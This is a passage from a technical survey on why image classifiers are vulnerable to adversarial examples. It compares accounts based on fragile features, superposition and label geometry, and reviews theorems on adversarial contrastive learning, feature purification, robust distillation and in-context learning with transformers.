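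In a further experiment, Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting from random noise, which contains no visible object. They altered the noise until a self-supervised model treated it like a particular photograph, then gave it that photograph's label. The table shows how well models with each kind of training learned CIFAR-10 classes from these altered images. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

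| Model that supplied the fragile features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

The contrastive row is good evidence that self-supervised models also have fragile features, and that these differ from those of supervised models. The masked row is less clear, because contrastive learning gained almost as much from those images as masked learning did.

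#### Attacks transfer poorly between kinds of training

If different kinds of training produce different fragile features, an attack on a model trained one way should seldom fool a model trained another way. Li and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4/255, attacks transferred well among three supervised architectures but poorly between supervised and self-supervised models, even when the architecture was the same.

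They also found that an attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. But some of this gap comes from how the contrastive attack works. Without the random augmentations and the small extra network that SimCLR uses only in pre-training, the contrastive attack lowered accuracy to 59.76%. An attack that pushed the features away from those of the clean image lowered it to 33.20%. The fragile features of the two kinds of training are therefore only partly separate.

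### Robust features did not produce robust encoders

Li and colleagues also tested whether fragility comes only from fragile features in the data. If it did, any model trained on a robust dataset should resist attack. They built two robust versions of CIFAR-10, one from a supervised encoder and one from a contrastive encoder, both adversarially trained. They then trained the four kinds of model on these datasets without adversarial examples, added linear classifiers, and ran AutoAttack at 4/255, half the usual budget.

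With the supervised encoder's dataset, the supervised model had 3.52% robust accuracy and the least robust of the four models had 0.23%. With the contrastive encoder's dataset, the supervised model had 2.21% and the least robust had 1.16%. The masked and diffusion models tended to do slightly better than the others, but no model had useful robustness.

Even supervised learning did worse than the original experiment suggested. A supervised classifier reached 81.79% clean accuracy after training on a robust dataset made from a network that had been trained to resist attacks with a limited total change. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 19.49% when the total change was limited and 12.37% when each pixel could change by up to 4/255. Without random flips and crops during training, the 19.49% fell to 8.24%, while clean accuracy fell by only four points. The images were the same, so robustness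 must depend on the training procedure as well as the data.

Li and colleagues infer that vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data. Their result could also mean that the robust datasets still contain fragile features, because the construction method can't remove them directly. It relies on the assumption that any features the robust network doesn't use will be unrelated to the label. Either way, a pretext task that steers an encoder towards robust features is unlikely to be enough without attacks or some other constraint on how far the features can move.

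A model can also gain better robust features without losing its fragile ones. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) changed contrastive training by perturbing the features, without needing PGD on the pixels. This strengthened the encoder's robust features but had no significant effect on its fragile ones, which is some evidence against the view that richer features are enough to make a model robust.

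### Superposition: too many features for the space

A competing explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to how networks store features. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with 500 dimensions can hold only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but many more if they overlap slightly. This packing is called superposition, and it works because most features are inactive on any one image.

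The cost is interference. If feature i has direction v_i (of length 1) and strength a_i, the network's reading of feature j is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Suppose the "wheel" direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other directions. If three of those are fully active in an ordinary picture, they add 0.3 to the "wheel" reading, and the network can learn to ignore readings below 0.5. An attacker who activates all 100 to only 0.1 each adds 1.0, as much as a real wheel would.

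Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelled images, suggesting that the perturbations teach a new network about real classes because they are interfering combinations of useful features.

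Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. Its reconstruction errors were smaller on more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the account, but Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet-18 to see whether robustness changed.

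*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derives the best attack on a small linear network from the overlaps between its features. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this attack. When the network had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred 5% of the time between networks whose features had unrelated arrangements, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the same arrangement.

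In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes well when the last layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). The last layer of a real classifier usually has hundreds of dimensions, but strong weight decay can make a network use only a few of them. Strong weight decay raised the correlation to 0.79, compared with 0.14 under light weight decay. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

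#### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't always. They counted effective features as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where p_i is feature i's share of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder. Four equally active features give F = 4, and one dominant feature gives a value close to 1. Adversarial training increased F in large networks with easy tasks and reduced it in small networks with hard ones. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and grew as much as fourfold in the deep ones. A network can therefore become more robust while packing in more features, which counts against the simplest version of the superposition account.

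Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the two accounts in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* In a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features, leaving fewer features to pack. This is suggestive, but the weak features never exceeded 0.2. By a rough calculation, the attack was several times that size, so almost any method of resisting it would have to drop those features.

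*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives another geometric explanation for adversarial examples. The set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class has far more dimensions than the set of natural images that people would assign to it, so there are many directions in which an image can be changed to fool the network.

### Does training on labels create the weakness?

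Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, argues that supervised training has to leave some sensitivity to directions that won't matter in use. The proof concerns a simple model in which the label is a number:

$$y = w_s \cdot s + \rho\, w_n \cdot n + \text{noise}$$

Here s is the signal, n is a nuisance such as scanner noise that happened to predict diagnoses in the training data, and ρ is the strength of that link. The best predictor of y changes by ρ when n moves one unit along w_n. If the layers after the encoder can magnify a change in the features at most L times, the features themselves must move by at least ρ/L. With ρ = 0.5 and L = 2, that is 0.25. The average squared movement under random noise of strength σ then has a minimum of order

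$$\frac{\sigma^2 \rho^2}{L^2}$$

The nuisance in this model is much like a fragile feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it, because it predicts the training labels. Calling it irrelevant is a judgement about how people will use the model. Rajput proves the result only for this linear case, and the bounds were loose by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on a vision transformer.

The experiments mostly examine how the features are laid out. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Rajput divided the average distance within a class by the average distance between class centres. The ratio was 1.093 after ordinary training, 1.353 after adversarial training and 0.904 when training also kept the features stable under random noise. The noise method made classes tighter but did little for robustness. Under a one-step attack at 4/255, its accuracy was 45.30%, compared with 44.50% for ordinary training.

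### Predictions for self-supervised models

Rajput argues that the minimum sensitivity comes from the labels. If so, it shouldn't apply to an encoder during self-supervised pre-training, but it should return if someone then fine-tunes the whole network on clean labelled images. Chen and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed all robustness, which fits this argument but also fits the simpler explanation that nothing in the ordinary training loss preserves robustness. The argument doesn't predict that a self-supervised encoder will be more robust, because a minimum sensitivity under supervised training doesn't limit how sensitive a self-supervised encoder can be. Rajput notes that methods such as SimCLR and BYOL gain stability from unlabelled data but reports no tests of them.

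Superposition gives a less favourable prediction. A contrastive encoder has to tell individual images apart, not just ten classes, so it plausibly needs more features in the same number of dimensions. Interference between them would then make the encoder more fragile, unless it had spare capacity. The superposition experiments used only toy models and supervised networks, so this prediction is untested. Researchers could start testing it by counting effective features in supervised and SimCLR encoders of the same size.

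Poor transfer of attacks between models with different kinds of training fits both accounts, because the models could learn different fragile features or learn similar features and arrange them differently. The lack of a consistent advantage for undefended self-supervised encoders also fits both, since each account allows a pretext task to have weaknesses of its own.

A clearer test would be to add to every training image a faint pattern that predicts its label, train supervised and self-supervised encoders on the same images, and measure how much each encoder's features change when the pattern is altered. If the self-supervised encoder's features did not change, but it was as easy to fool with other perturbations as the supervised one, patterns that predict labels could not be the main source of its fragility.

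## What the theorems prove and what they leave unexplained

Fragile features and superposition are accounts of what an attack exploits, but neither derives the finished classifier's robustness from the pretext task. A full theory would do that, predict which pretext task or training setting works better, and apply to the deep networks people use. Existing theorems each meet part of this standard, and most of them are about contrastive learning.

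### From contrastive loss to classification loss

Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, prove that a low contrastive loss under attack guarantees a low classification loss under attack. In their model, every image belongs to a hidden class. A positive pair is two images drawn independently from the same class, and a negative is an image from a randomly chosen class. With one negative, the loss depends on the margin

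$$v = f(x')\cdot\big(f(x^+) - f(x^-)\big)$$

Here x′ is the attacked image, and v is large when its features match the positive better than the negative. The loss ℓ(v) can be log₂(1 + e^(−v)), which is 1 when v is zero and approaches 0 as v grows. L_con is the average loss when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the features of the positive and the negative with the averages for their classes, μ₊ and μ₋. Because ℓ is convex, the loss at an average margin is never more than the average loss, so this can only lower the total.
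2. Treat the result as a classifier. Scoring each class c by f(x)·μ_c gives a linear classifier, the mean classifier, whose margin between two classes is f(x′)·(μ₊ − μ₋). When the two classes differ, the lowered loss is this classifier's loss under attack.
3. Allow for false negatives. Let q be the chance that the negative shares the image's class. The two averages then cancel, so v is zero and the loss is 1 whatever the attacker does.

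Together these steps give L_con ≥ (1 − q)L_mean + q. The best linear classifier does at least as well as the mean classifier, so

$$L_{\mathrm{best}} \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{mean}} \;\le\; \frac{L_{\mathrm{con}} - q}{1-q}$$

With ten equally common classes, q is 0.1. If the contrastive loss under attack is 0.46, the classification loss is at most 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 1, so the classifier gets at most 40% of attacked images wrong, and its robust accuracy is at least 60%.

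This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the classifier only chooses between two classes and guessing would get 50%. It beats guessing only when the contrastive loss is below 0.55. With all ten classes, a misclassified image must also be misclassified in at least one of the nine two-class comparisons between its true class and another class, so the error is at most nine times the average two-class loss. Guaranteeing 50% robust accuracy then requires a contrastive loss of at most 0.15, and false negatives alone keep that loss above 0.1.

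The bound weakens further with more negatives, because it divides the loss by the chance that none of them shares the image's class. With ten classes, this multiplies the loss by 1.1 for one negative, 8 for 20 and 194 for 50, and contrastive training often uses hundreds. The subtracted term for false negatives offsets some of this increase, but it doesn't offset the increase in the sampling error described below.

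This looks like a weakness of the proof and not of contrastive learning. For clean images, Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared a contrastive loss that uses all other images as negatives with a version that leaves out the false ones. With C equally common classes, the two differ by at most

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

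This is 0.60 for ten classes and 0.007 for a thousand, whatever the architecture or augmentation. They don't consider attacks.

Zou and Liu also need a term for the difference between the training images and new ones. For a neural network, this term grows with the size of the weights and with the square root of the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. With 11 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-18, and 50,000 examples, the square root alone is about 15. A loss of 1 is no better than guessing, so the full bound is not useful for a network of this size.

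The theorem still suggests ways to improve training. One is to penalise large weights. Zou and Liu tried this on CIFAR-10 with a three-layer network, and accuracy under PGD rose from 67.67% to 69.25% at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255). Another is to average the features of several positives and several negatives, which tightens the bound and improved robustness in their tests. Both results fit the theory, although weight penalties can reduce overfitting for other reasons.

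The bound can't predict how low the contrastive loss will go, or whether rotation prediction or masking would have worked better. It also requires the loss to be low in absolute terms. Ghofrani and colleagues' contrastive encoder resisted attacks on its pretext loss but not attacks on the classifier. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because resisting one attack doesn't make the worst-case contrastive loss small.

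### How far attacked features move

A second group of bounds uses the difference between the features of clean and attacked inputs. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves for several loss functions and tasks that stable features protect a linear classifier, which is the basic claim of the invariance view.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, connect the movement to the contrastive loss:

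$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} - L_{\mathrm{clean}} \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{2 - 2\tau\big(\ln(M+1) - L_{\mathrm{con}}\big)}$$

B is the fastest rate at which the classification loss can change as the features move, M is the number of negatives and τ is the temperature. The expression τ(ln(M+1) − L_con) stands in for the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked features. If this similarity is 0.9 and B is 4, the attack could add up to 1.8 to the loss, while guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. At a similarity of 0.99, the limit is 0.57. The guarantee is therefore informative only for an encoder whose features hardly move under attack.

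Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, compare the whole distribution of attacked features with the clean one. Their first bound has the form

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} \;\le\; \sqrt{L_{\mathrm{clean}}}\,\left(1 + \sqrt{D}\right)$$

L_clean is the usual classification loss, L_adv is the average square root of that loss under attack, and D measures the difference between the two distributions. If L_clean is 0.04 and D is 4, the bound is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. L_clean is then replaced by the contrastive loss on clean images, plus a correction that depends on the number of negatives.

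As printed, this bound seems too strong, because D ignores the classes. If an attack swapped the features of horses and trucks, the two distributions would be identical and D would be zero, but the classifier would get every image wrong. (DiffPure's first theorem has a similar limitation.) A later bound in the paper adds a contrastive loss between clean images and attacked images of the same class, which would be high after such a swap.

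Tran and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that ordinary contrastive learning on clean images should help robustness as well as clean accuracy. Their experiments support this, as did ACL's dual stream. The parts of their method more specific to the theory add little. With a frozen encoder and a linear classifier trained on clean images, contrastive training on clean and attacked images gave 40.91% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Adding a network that pushes the two distributions together raised this to 41.51%, and also seeking flatter minima raised it to 41.69%. The added network estimates a measure other than D, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

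The most relevant result for the denoising view is that a low reconstruction error under attack can't guarantee robustness without some condition on the classifier. Liu and colleagues prove this with an artificial example in which an autoencoder restores attacked images almost perfectly, but the classifier applied to the restored images still fails. The classifier is confident and correct at the exact clean images but wrong at points very close to them, so even a tiny restoration error is enough to make it fail. This is a problem for any theory of masked pre-training based only on how well the network restores images.

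### What small networks learn

The bounds take the encoder's final loss as given. Feature-learning theory instead tries to work out what a network learns during training. The mathematics is manageable only for small networks and artificial data, usually the sparse-coding model

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns of M are the possible features, such as "wheel" or "ear". The vector z gives the strength of each feature and is mostly zeros, because any one image contains few features. The term ξ is noise.

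In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) use this model to explain both fragility and adversarial training in a two-layer supervised network. Ordinary training makes each neuron respond mainly to a few features. But the other features all correlate slightly with the labels, so gradient descent also adds a faint trace of them, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, and a neuron has weight 1 on its own feature and 0.005 on every other. An ordinary image with ten active features of strength 1 adds at most 0.05 to the neuron's input through the small weights. An attacker can add 0.005 of every feature, a perturbation of length only 0.5, and raise the input by about 0.25. Without the small weights, the same perturbation would add only 0.005, which is too small to have much effect.

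Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the ordinary network has near-perfect clean accuracy and near-zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data. Adversarial training with a simple one-step attack removes the mixtures and makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same length, while changing the features only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the weights of neurons they measured in AlexNet and ResNet-34 were mostly similar before and after adversarial training.

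Dense mixtures resemble the interference in superposition, but they come from gradient descent. The network has enough room for the features in this model because they are all at right angles. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) similarly concludes that, on data with separate robust and fragile features, as in Ilyas and colleagues' account, ordinary training leads a two-layer network to a fragile solution and adversarial training leads it to a robust one.

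#### Contrastive learning in the same model

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, use similar data but make the noise much larger than the signal. Without augmentation, the two views of an image contain the same noise, so the network can match them by learning the noise. Their simplified augmentation gives one view a random half of the input values and the other view the remaining half. An active feature affects both halves, but the noise in one half doesn't help predict the noise in the other, so the network learns the features and ignores the noise.

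The theorem explains why contrastive learning needs augmentation, but it doesn't cover adversarial attacks. Wen and Li also show that, under their assumptions, the learned features resemble those from supervised training. This result gives no reason to expect a self-supervised encoder to be more robust than a supervised one.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) connects contrastive learning with feature purification. It proves that many networks come close to the lowest contrastive loss on clean images, including fragile ones whose neurons mix features. Among these networks, only those with nearly pure neurons also have a low loss under attack. This fits SimCLR's poor robustness, since its loss doesn't separate robust networks from fragile ones. The paper also proves that a purified encoder stays robust when the last layer is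 trained on clean images, as DynACL's encoder did in practice.

In the model, only attacks on pairs of different images purify the network. The network compares two images by multiplying their features and adding up the results. If an attack adds a little "wheel" to a horse, the total doesn't change when the other image is a second view of the same horse, because that view's "wheel" feature is zero. The total does change when the other image is a truck, because a truck's "wheel" feature is not zero.

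The theory therefore predicts that negatives are essential, but BYORL and 3SAT both produced robust encoders without them in real networks. One possible reason is that the two views in the model have exactly the same features and differ only in noise, whereas cropping a real photograph can remove a feature, such as a wheel. Xing and colleagues also fix the relation between the network's two layers and study the best possible solution, without showing that training reaches it.

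### When a robust teacher makes a student worse

The best example of what feature-learning theory can predict is adversarial distillation. In this method, a student network trains on attacked images to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher. A more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces this to images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18s with six methods, and all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 training images. For a larger network the number was 1,559, so these images aren't simply mislabelled.

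Lee and Chung's model has two robust features, and the student can represent only one of them. When an image contains only the other feature, the student has no basis for a decision and gives each of the two classes a probability of 0.5. The gradient of its loss with respect to its score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If the teacher gives 0.99, the gradient is −0.49, and the student can reduce its loss only by memorising the noise in that image. Lee and Chung prove that this memorised noise eventually overwhelms the useful feature on new images.

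The theory predicts that a good teacher should be uncertain about the images its student can't learn. In tests on real images, the teacher's uncertainty about those hard-to-learn images was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. This makes the theory more useful than most in this area, because people can use it to choose a teacher before training the student. But the theory assumes rather than proves that the student can't detect the second feature, and its training attack changes only the part of the image that contains the signal. It also concerns class probabilities, so it doesn't directly cover DeACL, whose student copies features from a teacher that isn't robust.

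### Transformers that stay robust on new tasks

Other theoretical work studies whether robustness gained in pre-training can carry over to unseen tasks through in-context learning, where a transformer receives a few labelled examples and an unlabelled query in one input and predicts the query's label without changing its weights. The model is pre-trained on many small classification tasks with attacked queries. These tasks have labels, so the results concern adversarial pre-training in general rather than self-supervision.

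The first theory of this kind, by Soichiro Kumano and colleagues, covered a one-layer transformer and data whose features had only two strengths. It bounded the average margin, which doesn't determine accuracy because a few large margins can offset many mistakes. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves a much stronger result about robust accuracy itself.

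Each task has two classes with normally distributed inputs. Before a random rotation that differs from task to task, the classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The attacker can change the query by a total length of at most b. The most robust classifier possible has weights

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \lambda\,\|w\| = b$$

Suppose two features have means 1 and 0.3 and variances 1 and 0.01. With no attack, λ is zero and the weights are 1 and 30, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the second feature, which is weak but very consistent. The average score for an image of the right class is 10, but an attack of length 0.58 can lower it by about 17. At this attack length, the best λ is 1, and the weights become 0.50 and 0.30. The average score is now 0.59, and the attack can lower it by only 0.34.

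Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer, pre-trained on T attacked tasks, can find this classifier for a new task from N clean examples. Its robust error exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

Ordinary pre-training leads to the classifier with λ = 0. Even with unlimited tasks and examples, this classifier remains less robust than the best classifier, except in special cases, such as when all features have the same variance.

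The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The transformer uses linear attention, a simplified form of the usual mechanism.
- All tasks share the same μ and Σ and differ only in their rotation. The right λ is therefore the same for every task, so the model can store it in its weights during pre-training.
- The attack is shorter than μ, so it can't cancel the average difference between the classes.
- The number of layers is at least the number of distinct variances among the features that help separate the classes. (Two layers nearly sufficed in an experiment where this number was ten.)
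- Training finds the best possible weights within a size limit. Kumano proves that gradient-based training gets there only for a two-layer model with at most two such variances, where it updates a single weight matrix.

In the theory, robustness can also lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. Ordinary prediction needs one example to get close to the best possible error, while getting equally close with robust prediction takes a number proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values. Schmidt and colleagues found the same gap for ordinary training sets.

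Experiments with standard six-layer transformers suggest that the main result isn't limited to linear attention. The tests used pairs of classes that had not appeared in pre-training, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. Despite the 25-point gain on Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy there was only 2.8 points better than guessing.

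### Why a complete explanation is hard

Some theorems cover self-supervision, some cover attacks, and one covers augmentation. None covers all three together:

| Theory | Training task | Attack during training | Augmentation | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and Liu | Contrastive | Worst case | None | Fully connected, limited weights |
| Tran and colleagues | Contrastive | Worst case | None | General encoder, linear classifier |
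| Wen and Li | Contrastive | None | Random masking | One hidden layer |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Supervised | One step | None | Two layers |
| Xing and colleagues | Contrastive | One step | None | Two layers |
| Kumano | Many labelled tasks | Worst case | None | Linear transformer |

Adversarial training is difficult to analyse because it consists of two linked optimisations, in which the current weights determine the attack and the attack determines the next weights. Allen-Zhu and Li follow this process from start to finish, but only for a small supervised network. Xing and colleagues instead study the best solution, so their theorem can't explain why one training schedule works better than another, or, for example, why DynACL gains from weakening its augmentation gradually.

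In practice, the attack is also only approximate. Zou and Liu's guarantee requires the highest contrastive loss that any permitted change can cause, but PGD may find a lower one, so putting the PGD figure into their formula doesn't guarantee anything. The strength of the training attack can matter a great deal, as it did for BYORL, although a single attack step is enough in Allen-Zhu and Li's model.

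The bounds assume that a positive pair is two independent images from the same class, but in real pre-training it is two crops of one photograph. The assumption therefore relies on label information that real pre-training doesn't have. Wen and Li's theorem shows why weak augmentation is bad for learning features, but it leaves out attacks, so it can't explain Luo and colleagues' finding that strong augmentation hurts robustness. Predicting the best augmentation strength would require a model that includes both augmentation and attacks.

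In *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2021) compare pretext tasks and prove that contrastive learning beats autoencoders and generative adversarial networks in a linear setting. Their comparison covers how well each method recovers features and performs on later tasks, but not how well it resists attacks. A similar theorem for robust accuracy would do much to explain why one pretext task helps more than another.

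Most of the bounds also cover only a linear classifier on a frozen encoder. Full fine-tuning changes the encoder whose loss or features the theorem describes, so the guarantee no longer applies. The bounds therefore don't explain some of the largest effects, such as the loss of all robustness after clean fine-tuning and the gain from masked pre-training before adversarial fine-tuning. To explain that gain, a theory would have to show how the starting weights affect adversarial training, perhaps by changing which solution it reaches or how soon it overfits.

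A bound on worst-case loss holds for every attack within the budget, but experiments measure accuracy under particular attacks. RoCL did much better under PGD than under AutoAttack, so a theory fitted to its PGD result could be explaining a weakness of PGD. Kumano's theorem covers attacks that change the query, but not attacks that change the examples in the prompt. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) considers attacks on those examples in related work on language models. Liu and Wei's compression account of purification came closer than most to predicting a measured accuracy, but only when the random draws were fixed and known.
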